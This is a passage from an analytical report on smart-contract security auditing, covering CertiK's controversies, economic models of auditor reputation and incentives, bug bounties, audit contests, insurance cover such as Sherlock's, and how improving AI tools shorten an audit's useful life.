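CertiK's next troubles came more from its conduct than from missed flaws. In 2024 its staff found a flaw in Kraken, a large centralised exchange, and used it to take about $3 million. CertiK maintained that this was a "whitehat" operation, meaning a security test by well-meaning hackers. Such hackers normally take only enough to prove that a flaw exists, then report it. DL News' *CertiK plans IPO as firm works to regain trust after numerous blunders* (2026) says that CertiK appeared to break the industry's standards and that the reason remains unclear. Rekt News says that CertiK returned the money after the criticism began. The best defence of CertiK is that taking $3 million might show that Kraken's alarms did not work on large withdrawals, but a client could reasonably ask whether it wanted a firm that would run such a test without permission.

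Earlier the same year, someone took over CertiK's X account after an employee fell for a phishing message. The harm was small compared with the thefts CertiK investigates, but phishing is one of the dangers security firms warn their clients about.

Rekt News also relays accusations about OpenBounty, a site that collected reports of software flaws. OpenBounty came out of Shentu Chain, a blockchain project that CertiK founded as CertiK Chain. A security researcher who uses the name h0wlu opened a test account and found forms for reporting flaws in other organisations' programmes, including those of Uniswap and Ethereum. The forms sent the reports to a web address containing "CertiK". Whoever ran the site could have learned of serious flaws before the affected projects did, which would be alarming. Rekt News offers no evidence that anyone misused a report, and it presents the accusations as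 unproven.

The same article quotes Matías Barrios, an engineer at Halborn, who says CertiK often relies on automated scans and skips the manual review and testing. CertiK's 15-day audit of 1inch Mooniswap does not fit that description, but both accounts could be true of different clients who paid different amounts. Barrios also says CertiK is popular because so many companies need its "seal of approval". If so, a missed flaw would drive away few customers, as long as the seal still impressed the people they wanted to reach. Barrios works for a competitor and gives no figures.

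In 2025 CertiK apologised for having audited a stablecoin launched by Huione Guarantee, a Cambodian online marketplace. Criminals used the marketplace to launder stolen money and trade hacking tools and personal data. Some of its sellers offered shock collars and stun batons to operators of forced-labour compounds. CertiK said a client registered in the United States had supplied the code, and it gave its fee to charity.

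Ronghui Gu, CertiK's chief executive and co-founder, later described the episode as a wake-up call. According to Gu's account in Knight (2026), *How CertiK rebuilt trust after Huione-related backlash*, CertiK tightened its checks on clients, hired outside help with them, and now watches how clients use its reports after publication. These measures are sensible, and watching how clients use reports would have helped in earlier cases where projects used CertiK's name to promote themselves. Knight relies on Gu's word for the changes, and no outside source confirms how well they work.

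### CertiK's business since then

None of this drove CertiK out of the market. In January 2026 CertiK (2026) claimed more than 5,000 business clients, more than 180,000 flaws found and a valuation of over $2 billion, and announced that it planned to go public. Binance, the crypto exchange, had just become its largest investor after a further investment that Gu put in the tens of millions of dollars. At the end of November 2026 the firm was still winning new work. IT Business Net's *Brazil’s CVM DLT Pilot Advances Securities Tokenization* (2026), a press release, describes CertiK's part in assessing the security of a project that a company called ABToken has proposed for a pilot programme run by Brazil's securities regulator. The regulator did not hire CertiK, but ABToken, which was seeking the regulator's approval, evidently thought that CertiK's name would help, or at least do no harm.

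These claims are weaker evidence than they look. The number of clients is a running total since the firm's founding, so it would keep growing even if most clients left after one audit. In a Forbes China interview that it reprints on its site, CertiK also claimed "more than 5,000 clients" when its count of flaws found stood at 150,000. That count later rose by 30,000 while the published client figure stayed the same. New business may have slowed, or CertiK may just round its figures generously.

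In the same interview, CertiK claims a market share of more than 60%. Landsman and colleagues found that the largest audit firms, including CertiK, together had at most 53%. CertiK might be measuring its share by revenue, or only among certain kinds of security companies, but its figure is not evidence that it kept its share of audits.

CertiK's valuation has not visibly grown either. The firm was worth $2 billion by early 2022, before the Merlin, Kraken and Huione scandals, and it claimed "more than $2 billion" four years later. The flat figure cannot measure what the scandals cost, because crypto markets fell sharply in 2022 and later recovered, and private companies often repeat an old valuation until they raise money again. A firm with an unblemished record might have been worth much more by 2026, but nobody can observe that alternative, so the market-share test, despite its faults, is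 better evidence than the history of one firm that survived.

Binance's investment in CertiK isn't a neutral judgment of CertiK's work either. CertiK lists Binance as a client, and its scores can appear in Binance's wallet, so Binance may value CertiK for its reach and data as much as for the quality of its audits.

The plan to list the company became less definite within weeks. Gu told Knight in February 2026 that there was no concrete plan or timeline and that the media had exaggerated his remarks, but CertiK itself had referred to a "roadmap toward a public listing" in its announcement. Gu also said that protocol audits were still the main source of revenue and would remain so, but that demand was growing from large banks, which want formal verification. If banks come to provide much of CertiK's income, its reputation among users of small DeFi projects will matter less to it.

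A company that sells shares to the public in the United States usually has to publish two or three years of audited accounts. If CertiK listed there in 2027, its accounts could show whether revenue fell after the Huione affair in 2025, and perhaps after the Kraken dispute in 2024. They would begin too late to show any effect from Merlin.

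## Why clients may not punish a failed auditor

*Why Team Finance Was Exploited for $14.5 Million Despite Its Audit*, a blog post by the audit firm Hacken about a 2022 theft, says, "The auditor vouches for the final score with their reputation." On this view, a firm that misses a dangerous flaw will lose business, so it has a reason to look hard. But an audit firm has separate reputations with the teams that pay it and the depositors who rely on its badge. A theft damages its reputation with depositors, and costs it money only if their reaction affects whether teams hire it.

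### Two audiences

A project team wants a quick, fairly priced audit from a firm whose name users recognise, with findings it can fix before launch. Depositors want the auditor to catch every flaw that could cost them money. These interests overlap because a theft often ruins the team too, but they conflict when an auditor finds a deep design flaw a week before an announced launch. Depositors would want the team to start again, while the team may wish it had hired a less thorough auditor.

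Knechel, Maex and Park find that a recognised auditor's name is worth paying for, with benefits in token prices as well as deposits. In the three months after an audit, prices rose about 30% if the audit firm attracted many mentions on Twitter. If it attracted few, the gain was about 4% and not distinguishable from zero. Gains were also about 29% after long reports and 11% after short ones. Some of these gains may have come from growing projects choosing popular auditors.

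Credit rating agencies, which earn most of their fees from the borrowers they rate, have the same two audiences. *Two-sided reputation in certification markets* (Bouvard and Levy, 2013) quotes two former Moody's executives. Thomas McGuire said the agency's main motive was to preserve its track record. Mark Froeba described a systematic effort to make the agency "business-friendly", which left it less likely to give a tougher rating than its competitors.

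Bouvard and Levy built a mathematical model of this conflict. A seller knows whether its product is good or bad, and may pay a certifier a fixed fee in advance. The certifier passes every good product, and its accuracy is the probability that it catches a bad one. Buyers see only whether the product passed. Sellers of good products want an accurate certifier, because buyers then pay more for whatever it passes. Sellers of bad products also benefit from buyers' trust, but only if their products have a chance of passing, so above some level of accuracy they stop applying and the certifier loses their fees. The certifier's profit is therefore highest when people think it is moderately accurate, and one that seems too strict can gain by doing worse work, even though its fee doesn't depend on the result.

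This effect is probably weaker in smart-contract audits. Suppose a badge is worth $1 million to a dishonest team and an audit costs $50,000. The team profits on average from applying if it has more than a 5% chance of passing, so an auditor could catch nearly 95% of dishonest teams without deterring them. The model also assumes that sellers know when their product is bad. That is true of a team planning a rug pull, but an honest team does not know about the flaw in its code and would usually want the auditor to find it. Honest teams are more likely to pressure auditors over cost and delay.

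*Repeated Interaction and Rating Inflation* (Frenkel, 2015) models a rating agency that wants a public reputation for credibility among investors and a private one for leniency among the issuers who pay it. It predicts inflated ratings where there are few issuers, as in the market for mortgage-backed securities, because the same issuers keep coming back and learn how the agency behaves. Thousands of protocols buy audits, many of them only once, so a private reputation for leniency is harder to build. However, a lenient auditor hardly needs one when anyone can look up its published reports, which is how TechRate found plenty of clients.

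### From a theft to a lost client

The argument that reputation keeps auditors careful depends on four premises:

1. Outsiders see the failure.
2. They trace it to the auditor's work.
3. Depositors then trust the firm's badge less.
4. Clients therefore leave the firm, or new ones avoid it.

If any of these is false, the firm pays little for a failure.

**Outsiders may not see the failure.** Failures are easier to see in crypto than in most markets, since anyone can watch the money leave on a public ledger. But a theft reveals a missed flaw only if a thief finds it. Euler's faulty function was public for eight months, and if the attacker had never noticed it, Sherlock's reputation would not have suffered. Some thefts also get less attention than others. Knechel, Maex and Park started from 267 breaches on two public lists and dropped 208 of them because neither of the databases they used covered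 the protocol. Careless auditors of small, obscure projects may have failed many times without a prospective client hearing of it.

**Clients trace the failure to the auditor's work.** This premise fails most often in crypto. Team Finance lost $14.5 million in October 2022. Blockworks' *DeFi Platform Exploited for $14.5M Despite Security Audits* reports that CertiK had audited the platform in June 2021 and Coinspect had reviewed its code in March 2022. To decide which firm to blame, if either, a client would have to find out which version of the code each one read and when the flaw appeared. In its post on Team Finance, Hacken advised teams to get a new review after every significant change, which is good advice but also puts much of the responsibility on the client.

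Raft named the auditors who had missed the flaw, which made them easy to blame. Clients have a motive to do this because it draws attention away from their own mistakes, and auditors have a motive to reply that the code was out of scope, as some of Cork's auditors did. A depositor who can't read code may reasonably give up on working out who was at fault.

Having several auditors makes this worse, because each can blame the others. Bouvard and Levy find another problem that arises even without disputes over blame. When a second certificate is cheap, every seller who applies to one certifier applies to both, so the certifiers share the same customers instead of competing for them. Together they earn most if the combined process is moderately accurate, so each has a reason to be less accurate than it would be alone, especially if the other has a good reputation. In crypto, auditors could also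 be less careful when they expect another firm to check the same code. Despite both effects, a second team may still find what the first one missed.

People also blame auditors for thefts that no code review could have prevented, such as those that use a stolen password. This weakens the incentive to be careful, because if clients leave after these thefts as readily as after a missed flaw, careful firms lose business along with careless ones.

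There is some evidence that depositors trust an auditor's badge less after a protocol it reviewed is breached. Knechel, Maex and Park examined 28 breaches of at least $1 million each between 2020 and mid-2022 and followed the other protocols that the same auditor had recently reviewed. Over about a week, deposits at those protocols fell by roughly 3 to 6 percentage points more than at clients of other auditors. The difference was statistically significant in all six checks, which used different time windows and methods. Part of it may not be about the auditor, since similar protocols may hire the same firm and depositors may have feared that they shared a flaw. Token prices at the auditor's other clients fell by only 1 to 2%, which is not distinguishable from zero.

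Publicity may also offset some of the harm a breach does to the auditor. Mentions of the auditor on Twitter rose by about 30% in the week after a client's breach, though this result is only weakly significant. Many of those mentions were probably complaints, but mentions are also one of the study's measures of the publicity that makes an audit more valuable.

*I Experienced More than 10 DeFi Scams* (2024) found that many people who had lost money to frauds and hacks kept using DeFi without changing their security practices. If many victims do not become more careful, people who have only read about a theft are unlikely to start checking who audited a protocol. The withdrawals may come mainly from a few large depositors who do check.

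Clients may have little financial reason to leave an auditor that failed another protocol, even when depositors react. Suppose a protocol with $10 million in deposits loses 3 to 6% of them because its auditor failed someone else. If it earns 1% a year on deposits, which is an assumption, it loses $3,000 to $6,000 in revenue a year. Most DeFi protocols pay at least $25,000 for an audit, so hiring another firm just to win those deposits back would not make sense. Many clients also have no continuing contract to cancel, because they bought one audit before launch and do not plan another.

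New clients can avoid the firm, but they can learn little from one theft about how it compares with its rivals. Suppose 4% of a careless firm's clients suffer a theft and 2% of a careful firm's do. If each firm audits 100 protocols, the careless one can expect four clients to be robbed and the careful one two, a difference that chance can easily hide. Detecting it reliably would take about 1,100 clients of each firm, or nearly three years of work at 100 audits a quarter each. A team that disregards a single theft may therefore be reasoning well, particularly since the other firms it could hire have also had clients robbed. It would learn more from an account of what the auditor missed than from counting thefts.

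Accounting offers some evidence that clients care about quality when they can see it. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board inspects firms that audit listed companies. In a thesis essay written with Angela Pettinicchio, Mert found that clients prefer auditors that do better in those inspections. Smart-contract auditors have no comparable inspector, so a client who wants a careful firm has to rely on word of mouth, sample reports and the firm's own advertising.

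### When careful work pays

The first two premises determine how likely the auditor is to be blamed, and the last two determine how much business it loses. For a firm that cares only about money, extra care on an audit pays if

cost of extra care < (fall in failure risk) × (chance of blame) × (profit lost after a blamed failure)

The following example uses one published estimate. Landsman and colleagues put the short-term loss after a client's robbery at about 21% of a top-tier firm's market share, which they derive from the 4.2-point fall. The other numbers are assumptions:

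- The firm does 100 audits a quarter, all at the same fee.
- A failure costs it 21% of one quarter's fees, or 21 fees, after which business returns to normal.
- Its profit margin is 30%, so it loses 6.3 fees of profit.
- Extra care reduces the client's risk of theft by 2 percentage points.
- Clients always blame the auditor.

The right-hand side is then 0.02 × 1 × 6.3 = 0.126, so care is profitable only if it costs less than about 13% of a fee, or roughly $7,600 on a $60,000 audit. A firm with 10 audits a quarter loses 2.1 fees in revenue and 0.63 of a fee in profit when an audit fails, so its limit is about 1.3% of a fee, or $760.

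Neither sum would pay for much extra work. At a 30% margin, the firm's costs are 70% of the fee. If nearly all of that pays two reviewers, adding a third costs up to 35% of the fee, or $21,000. A large firm could afford a day or two of extra checking, and a small one perhaps an hour or two.

The assumptions also favor the argument for reputation. If the risk of theft is 4% and about a third of thefts bypass the code, extra care would have to prevent about three-quarters of the remaining thefts to cut the risk by 2 percentage points. If outsiders blamed the auditor only half the time, the large firm's limit would fall to about 6%.

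The limit could also be too low. If the large firm lost the business for a year instead of a quarter, which the market-share data cannot rule out, it could spend up to 50% of a fee on care, and a third reviewer would be worth hiring. Many auditors also care about their work for reasons other than money. But if the penalty is as brief as it appears, fear of losing clients justifies very little extra work.

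### Whether size makes an auditor careful

The gap between 13% and 1.3% illustrates a well-known argument from *Auditor size and audit quality* (DeAngelo, 1981). An accounting firm expects future profits from every client it keeps. If it overlooks a problem because one client threatens to leave, and others find out, it could lose the profits from all its other clients. A large firm has more to lose and depends less on any one client, so DeAngelo expected large firms to be more independent and to do better audits.

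This argument applies imperfectly to smart contracts. DeAngelo considered an auditor who finds a problem and hides it, whereas most DeFi failures seem to be flaws that nobody noticed. Companies also need an audit every year, while a protocol may buy one and never return, so most of an audit firm's future profits depend on new clients. The bond also consists only of profit, so if competition from the many new audit firms cut the large firm's margin from 30% to 10%, the most it could profitably spend on care would fall from 13% of a fee to about 4%.

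The more serious objection is that large firms survive scandals. If 4% of clients suffer a theft, a firm that does 100 audits a quarter can expect four of those clients to be robbed. If each theft cost the firm 21% of a quarter's fees, it would lose 84% of its fees every quarter, and no large audit firm could survive that. CertiK has survived, so each additional failure must cost a firm less when it already has many.

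At the extreme, clients might punish a firm as much for one theft in a quarter as for five. Suppose care lowers each client's risk of theft from 4% to 2%, and thefts are independent. For a firm with 100 audits, the chance of at least one theft falls only from 98% to 87%, because even a careful firm will probably have a client robbed. For a firm with 10 audits, it falls from 34% to 18%. The table shows what share of its fee each firm could profitably spend on care in this case.

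| Assumption about the penalty | Firm with 100 audits | Firm with 10 audits |
|---|---|---|
| Every failure costs 21% of a quarter's fees | 12.6% | 1.3% |
| As above, but clients blame the auditor half the time | 6.3% | 0.6% |
| As above, with certain blame, but the loss lasts four quarters | 50% | 5% |
| The firm loses 21% once, however many clients are robbed | 0.7% | 1.0% |

Under the last assumption, the small firm has slightly more reason to be careful than the large one. The truth is probably between the first row and the last, since an unusual run of failures at a large firm would be noticed. But size alone does not ensure careful work, and managers at a large firm that has survived scandals may come to expect that it will survive the next one.

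### Buying security and buying a badge

How a client reacts to a failure depends on what it wanted from the audit. A team that wanted secure code will ask whether the auditors had read the code that failed and what the firm has changed since. It will forgive the firm if keys were stolen, but worry if the auditors missed a reentrancy flaw. A team that wanted a badge has no reason to leave as long as exchanges, investors and wallet apps still accept the firm's name, even if the auditor was clearly at fault.

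Most teams probably want both better security and a better-known badge, and the published data cannot separate the two motives. Landsman and colleagues found that robbed clients of smaller audit firms often move to top-tier ones, which is consistent with either motive. Many of these clients also start bug bounties, which are a clearer sign of interest in security because a bounty pays out only when someone finds a flaw. Being robbed may lead some teams that bought audits for the badge to start buying them for security, but only after their users have lost money.

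Competition between auditors could lead clients who only want a badge to choose the same auditors as clients who want security. In Bouvard and Levy's model, when each seller can hold only one certificate, sellers of good products go to the more accurate certifier. Sellers of bad products have to follow, because a certificate that good sellers avoid is worthless. This works only if the sellers' customers can tell certifiers apart. In crypto, many depositors treat "audited" as a single category, so a client who only wants a badge can hire the cheapest firm and still get much of the benefit.

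A failed firm may therefore lose its careful clients and keep or replace the others. The market-share test could then show a full recovery even though the firm's clients had become riskier on average. That would make its badge less informative, because a badge is useful only if safe projects are more likely to buy it than unsafe ones.

### Arthur Andersen

Clients have left a failed auditor before. Arthur Andersen was one of the world's five largest accounting firms and audited Enron, an American energy company that hid its debts and went bankrupt in December 2001. Andersen's staff had destroyed documents about Enron, and in March 2002 the US Department of Justice charged the firm with obstruction of justice. A jury convicted it in June, and by the end of August it had stopped auditing public companies. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but by then the firm had no audit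 business left.

Enron seems to satisfy all four premises, but much of the pressure on clients to leave Andersen was legal. American public companies must file audited accounts, and a firm with a criminal conviction cannot audit them. Once prosecutors charged Andersen, a client that stayed risked having no valid audit, however highly it thought of Andersen's work. Some large clients left before the charge became public, which suggests that reputation mattered too, though they may also have seen the prosecution coming. Clients that left could move to four other large firms.

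Andersen's previous scandal did it less harm. In June 2001 it agreed to pay a $7 million penalty over its audits of Waste Management, a rubbish-collection company that had greatly overstated its profits. Andersen remained one of the five largest accounting firms until Enron collapsed.

Francis, Mehta and Zhao (2015) note that earlier evidence on auditors' reputations came from rare events, including a high-profile audit failure and the collapse of an audit firm. Regulators and courts usually get involved in such events, so this evidence cannot show how much clients would punish an auditor on their own. Accounting researchers also tend to treat reputation and lawsuit risk together as reasons for auditors to be careful, as in *Weak Incentives for Audit Quality*, a study of firms that audit securities brokers.

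Smart-contract auditors do not need a licence, so no regulator could take one away. Even if prosecutors charged an auditor with a crime, a protocol could usually hire it the next day without breaking any rule, and could still put the auditor's logo on its website.

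## Other ways to pay for security review, and who is liable

A fixed-fee audit firm earns the same amount whether it finds a dangerous flaw or misses it, and the risk of losing clients gives it reason to do only a little extra checking. Some crypto projects pay for review in ways that give the reviewer more to gain from finding a flaw, or more to lose from missing one.

| Arrangement | Who pays | Gain from finding a serious flaw | Loss from missing it |
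|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-fee audit | Project | Nothing beyond the fee | Some new clients, perhaps for a few months |
| Bug bounty | Project | A reward that rises with severity | Time |
| Audit contest | Project | A share of a prize pool, smaller if others find the same flaw | Time |
| Audit with cover | Project | No claim to pay | The payout, which falls on whoever funds the cover |

### Bug bounties

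A bounty usually starts after launch, has no end date and covers only the contracts the project lists. Euler, which set up a new programme after a theft in 2023, pays $200,000 to $1 million for a high-impact flaw in its contracts and $50,000 to $200,000 for a medium-impact one. The Ethereum Foundation (2025) offers up to $250,000 for flaws in Ethereum itself. The largest bounty on record is the $10 million a researcher earned in 2022 for reporting a flaw in the Wormhole bridge.

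A project with a bug bounty pays little if nobody finds anything. Reviewers choose themselves, so a specialist in one obscure kind of error can look at code that no audit firm would have assigned to them. But nobody has to look, and Landsman and colleagues note that small projects may attract few hunters. Someone who thinks a month's work has a 1% chance of earning $50,000 expects to make $500, and will probably spend the month on something else.

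The rules also leave gaps. Sherlock's own bounty on the platform Immunefi excludes issues that earlier audits had reported. This stops people from copying findings out of published reports, but it also means nobody is paid to press a team that ignored its auditors. Feng and colleagues found seven exploited flaws that auditors had reported and teams had ignored. Euler pays at most $25,000 for a critical flaw in its web interface, a fortieth of its top reward for a contract flaw. Web interfaces can be just as dangerous. In December 2021, attackers used a compromised one to take about $120 million from users of BadgerDAO, another protocol.

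Sherlock also pays the rewards for its own bounty directly. A project that both rates the severity of a report and pays for it has a reason to call a flaw minor. Projects that often underrate flaws will lose hunters, but a hunter with one valuable report has little bargaining power.

A thief who finds a flaw can steal far more than any bounty pays. Sherlock said after the Euler theft that its bounty for Euler was $500,000, while Euler's documents give $1 million. Even $1 million was about 0.5% of what the attacker took. Bounties therefore mainly give people who would not steal anyway a reason to look for flaws. They may also persuade a few undecided people to report what they find, since a legal $1 million can be worth more than a larger stolen sum that the police are looking for.

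### Whether bounties reduce theft

Only 4% of the protocols that Landsman and colleagues studied had a bounty before launch, but bounties make up 77% of the reviews that protocols arrange after launch. Landsman and colleagues say the share of protocols with a bounty rises by 15 to 20 percentage points within six months of a theft, from about 10%. But the odds they publish imply a rise of about 13 points, with a 95% range from 8 to 20.

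Landsman and colleagues also report that protocols suffer fewer and smaller thefts after adopting a bounty. They followed the protocols month by month, which gave them about 100,000 observations, and estimated the link in three ways:

- Comparing protocols with and without a bounty, and adjusting for measured features, they found that a bounty lowered the chance of a theft by 0.4 percentage points.
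- Comparing each protocol with itself at other times, they found a reduction of 1.7 points.
- Using the release of ChatGPT as an instrument, they found a reduction of 28 points.

All three are statistically significant, but the third cannot be right as an average effect, because a bounty cannot lower the risk of theft by 28 percentage points when the six-month risk is below 2%. The data contain a little over 300 thefts, so a typical protocol had roughly a 0.3% chance of a theft in any month and less than 2% in any six.

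The first estimate is believable if it covers six months, as the third does, because bounties would then prevent between a fifth and a third of thefts. If it covers a single month, the reduction is larger than the average risk.

Timing probably biases the second estimate. Suppose thieves rob a protocol in May and its team starts a bounty in July. The theft counts against the months without a bounty, and since few protocols suffer a second theft, the bounty seems to have made the protocol safer. The rise in adoption after thefts shows that this happens often. Bounties also tend to start late, whereas most thefts come early in a protocol's life. The estimate adjusts for the calendar year but not for the protocol's age, so the apparent benefit of a bounty may come from the lower risk of theft among protocols that have survived longer.

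ChatGPT's release is no more convincing as an instrument for bounties than it was for top-tier auditors. Landsman and colleagues argue that the release made teams with public code about 2.4 percentage points more likely to start a bounty, but they had already used it to explain why such teams hired fewer top-tier auditors. If the release had both effects and also helped teams check their own code, a later change in thefts cannot be attributed to any one of these changes.

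The result for auditors also requires thefts to have risen after the release among protocols with public code, compared with others, while the result for bounties requires them to have fallen. Both patterns could hold, because one analysis compares protocols by launch date and the other follows them over time, but then the instrument measures something different in each.

Bounties plausibly help, because they cover live code, including changes that no auditor saw, and some have paid for reports of flaws that would have cost users a great deal. Claims about their total value deserve less trust. Immunefi says its programmes have prevented $25 billion in losses, about three times what thieves are known to have taken from DeFi between 2016 and mid-2025. That figure probably includes all the money that a reported flaw could have exposed, whether or not a thief would have found the flaw.

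A bounty also cannot make up for a poor audit in the first weeks after launch, when the risk is highest and hunters have only begun to read the code.

### Audit contests

Code4rena, a platform that runs audit contests, says that a contest can start within 48 hours, usually lasts three to seven days and draws about 70 reviewers. Judges then grade the reports and discard the invalid ones. By Code4rena's count, around 280 contests have found more than 950 high-severity flaws, an average of between three and four per contest.

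The scoring gives the largest rewards for the most severe flaws, sometimes ten times as much for a critical flaw as for a medium one. Reviewers therefore compete for the same few prizes and often find the same flaws. The platform's highest earner, Christoph Michel, has won more than $1.3 million, and he was the only reviewer to report 80 of his 183 high-severity findings. Some duplication is useful, because several independent reports of one flaw suggest that the reviewers covered that part of the code well. But few reviewers will spend a week on a dull file where they expect to find nothing, which a firm paid a fixed fee should do routinely. Code4rena sets aside a small pool for minor findings to counter this.

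Some contests return much of the prize money to the project if nobody finds a medium or serious flaw. This appeals to teams that are confident in their code. But reviewers earn the least from carefully written code, so the best of them may avoid projects where a subtle flaw has already escaped several audits.

The KyberSwap theft followed both a contest and conventional reviews, which shows that a crowd can miss a flaw too. Sherlock, which ran that contest, now files its contest guides under a heading that marks them as replaced by an "audit engine". It is hard to tell from the heading whether contests stopped working or customers just stopped buying them.

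### Cover: Sherlock and Euler

Bounties and contests reward reviewers for finding flaws but do not penalize them for missing any. Sherlock tried to do both by reviewing a protocol's code and promising to pay if someone exploited a flaw in it. In 2021 it announced a package for Euler, one of its first clients, with a security assessment, a bounty and $10 million in cover. Euler, rather than its users, managed the cover, and it said that an unbiased third party would decide on claims. This matters because an auditor has an incentive to deny its own failures.

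The protocol paid a yearly premium, and Sherlock paid claims from a pool. According to DL News' *DeFi insurer Sherlock teeters on the edge after reserves fall 90%*, outside investors deposited a stablecoin in the pool, earned about 19% a year and could lose up to half their deposit on each claim. The pool attracted about $30 million after it opened in late 2021.

After the Euler theft, Sherlock agreed to pay $4.5 million. The Block reports that Euler had $7 million of cover by then, but that a separate limit tied to the size of the pool reduced the payment. Sherlock paid $3.3 million within a day or so. The $4.5 million was about 2% of the $197 million stolen, and less than half of the cover Sherlock had first announced.

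Sherlock had bought some protection of its own from Nexus Mutual, a member-run alternative to an insurer. Nexus Mutual's *Euler Finance Exploit* records that its members refused Sherlock's first claim, which did not account for a $500,000 deductible, and then approved $1 million, a quarter of the loss above the deductible.

The investors in the pool bore most of the rest. One told DL News that he had lost around 70% of his money, though not all of that was due to Euler. Sherlock had also lent some of the pool to earn interest, and lost $4 million when a trading firm defaulted. By spring 2023 the pool held $2.9 million, but Sherlock had promised $16.5 million of cover, so one large claim could have left it unable to pay.

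The price was also too low. Protocols paid 3% of the covered amount each year, which breaks even only if each protocol makes a full claim about once in 33 years. Landsman and colleagues found a 4% theft rate in a protocol's first six months. Even if a third of those thefts bypassed the code, the risk in those six months alone would be nearly as high as the premium for the year. Paying 19% on the shrunken pool would have cost slightly more than the roughly $500,000 in annual premiums on $16.5 million of cover. Jack Sanford of Sherlock admitted that thefts had been more frequent than expected and said the firm would probably have to raise its prices again.

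Unlike a fixed fee, the arrangement still made a missed flaw cost millions of dollars within days and threaten the firm's survival. Sherlock said at the time that no auditor had ever before paid back millions for a missed flaw. But the reviewers who read donateToReserves were mostly risking other people's money. The investors who stood to lose it now had to trust the reviewers in the depositors' place, and they could not judge the reviews any better than Euler's depositors could. DL News quotes one investor who accused Sherlock of playing down the risks.

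Sherlock now sells a smaller product called Shield, which covers exploits and bounty payments of up to $500,000. An earlier version of its terms included the cover with every audit. Under the current terms, it is not included by default and Sherlock decides which code qualifies, although one of its marketing pages still says every customer gets it. The amount of cover depends partly on the flaws the audit found.

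A $500,000 limit on cover is small compared with the typical theft, which Sherlock puts at $1.9 million. It could still affect how carefully the firm works if the firm pays claims with its own money. If extra care lowers a client's risk of a covered theft by two percentage points, it saves the auditor $10,000 on average. Under the same assumption, the fear of losing clients gave a firm with 100 audits a quarter an incentive of about $7,600, and a firm with 10 an incentive of $760. Cover would therefore more than double the large firm's incentive and multiply the small firm's about fourteenfold. Neither firm would have enough reason to add a third reviewer at $21,000, but with $1 million of cover the large firm would.

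Depositors could also learn more from an auditor's insurance cover than from a badge. An auditor that will insure one protocol for $500,000 but refuses to insure another is risking its own money on its opinion of them. This only works if the auditor publishes how much it will insure each protocol for and which ones it refuses.

### Letting depositors pay

Nexus Mutual also sells cover directly to users. Nine people who had bought cover for their Euler deposits received about $2.4 million in total. After the thief returned the stolen assets and Euler repaid its users, eight of the nine agreed to give the money back.

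With cover, the depositor whose money is at risk pays, chooses the provider and has their own claim. The provider has a reason to charge more for protocols with poor audits, so depositors could read the price as a rough measure of risk. But one protocol's loss of $197 million led to only nine approved claims, which suggests that few depositors bought cover.

Depositors are even less likely to pay for an audit. Safer code benefits everyone who uses a protocol, so each depositor does better by waiting for someone else to pay. The Uniswap Foundation's fund avoids this problem by paying from a common budget, though teams still choose their own auditors.

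### Certificates for everything except the code

Code audits rarely examine how a project guards its keys. Bonuccelli's *Beyond the Audit* presents a certificate meant to fill this gap. The Security Alliance (SEAL), a non-profit, wrote the standard and published a draft for comment in November 2025. Dedaub, the audit firm that published the article in September 2026, assesses its clients against the standard. Bonuccelli says audits usually leave out questions such as who holds the signing keys and how they store them, whether an attacker could tamper with the process for deploying new code, and who decides what to do when an alarm goes off at three in the morning.

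To show the need for it, Bonuccelli used AI to sort 135 thefts since January 2024 from Rekt's list. Operational failures of this kind made up a third of the thefts and two-thirds of the money, or 53% of the money excluding the largest theft. The share by number matches Beyer's, but both used Rekt's list, so Bonuccelli's count does not independently confirm Beyer's. In the first eight months of 2026, the share of money fell to 34%. Bonuccelli suggests that teams may be guarding their keys better, but warns that the year has few cases and one large theft with mixed causes.

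The certificate usefully extends what an outsider checks, but the client still pays, because Dedaub offers the assessment to its own clients. Many of the problems with audit badges could therefore return, such as clients choosing lenient assessors or a certificate staying in use after the practices it describes have changed. A company can lose a key through one employee's mistake the day after an assessment, so the certificate may go out of date faster than a code audit does. An open standard helps a little, since it gives different assessors the same list of questions.

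SEAL's other schemes do not depend on a badge. Its emergency line gives free help during an attack. Its Safe Harbor agreement lets a protocol authorise friendly hackers in advance to rescue money during a theft. In the Nomad theft, people who took money to protect it had to hope that the project and the police would believe them.

Several audit firms also sell continuous monitoring, in which software watches a protocol's transactions and raises an alarm when something looks wrong. It covers the live code after launch, even if that differs from the version the auditors read. An alarm helps only if someone can act on it in time. An attack that fits into a single transaction, as a flash loan must, is over before a person can read the message. KelpDAO reacted within the hour and was still too late. Monitoring protects best when the contract can pause itself automatically, but this adds a power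 that a thief could steal or an insider could abuse. The protocol normally pays for the service and can advertise it with a badge such as CertiK's.

### How long an audit stays useful

Auditors have usually told clients to get a new review when the code changes. Better AI tools are a reason to get one even when the code stays the same, because a flaw too obscure to be worth looking for in 2022 may be easy to find now.

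In the test by Landsman and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 model from 2023 found 62.5% of the known flaws, and GPT-4.1 found 84%. OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026) describes a harder kind of test, which uses 117 curated cases to measure whether AI agents can find, repair and exploit serious flaws in smart contracts. Zellic (2025), an audit firm, says its automated auditor detects flaws that thieves exploited and past audits had missed. However, Zellic chose the examples and sells the tool, and a flaw is easier to detect once it has been publicized. Still, AI tools are clearly getting better at finding flaws, so an audit report from several years ago should reassure a depositor less than it did when it came out.

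Suppose a protocol's audited code contains one serious flaw, and thieves have a steady 5% chance a year of finding it. The chance that they miss it for four years is 0.95 to the fourth power, or about 81%. If cheaper tools raise the yearly chance of discovery to 20%, the four-year figure falls to 41%, even though the code and the audit haven't changed. Defenders can use the same tools to scan their old code first, then fix the flaw or move the money. This favours teams that are still active and have a budget.

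If nobody can change a contract, or its developers have left, finding a flaw does not lead to a repair, and publishing the flaw shows thieves where to look. The only remedy may be to persuade users to withdraw their funds.

This is a reason for protocols that are still running to pay for security review in stages, with an audit before launch, a bounty afterwards and a cheap automated scan whenever the tools improve. It is also a reason to put a date on every badge.

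### Who pays when an audit fails

A protocol's team has a contract with its auditor and may be able to sue over careless work, but depositors usually have no such contract. Auditors write their published terms to keep it that way. CertiK tells visitors that it provides the information on its site "as is", accepts no responsibility for errors or omissions, and does not endorse or guarantee the projects that appear there. Separate terms govern its paid services.

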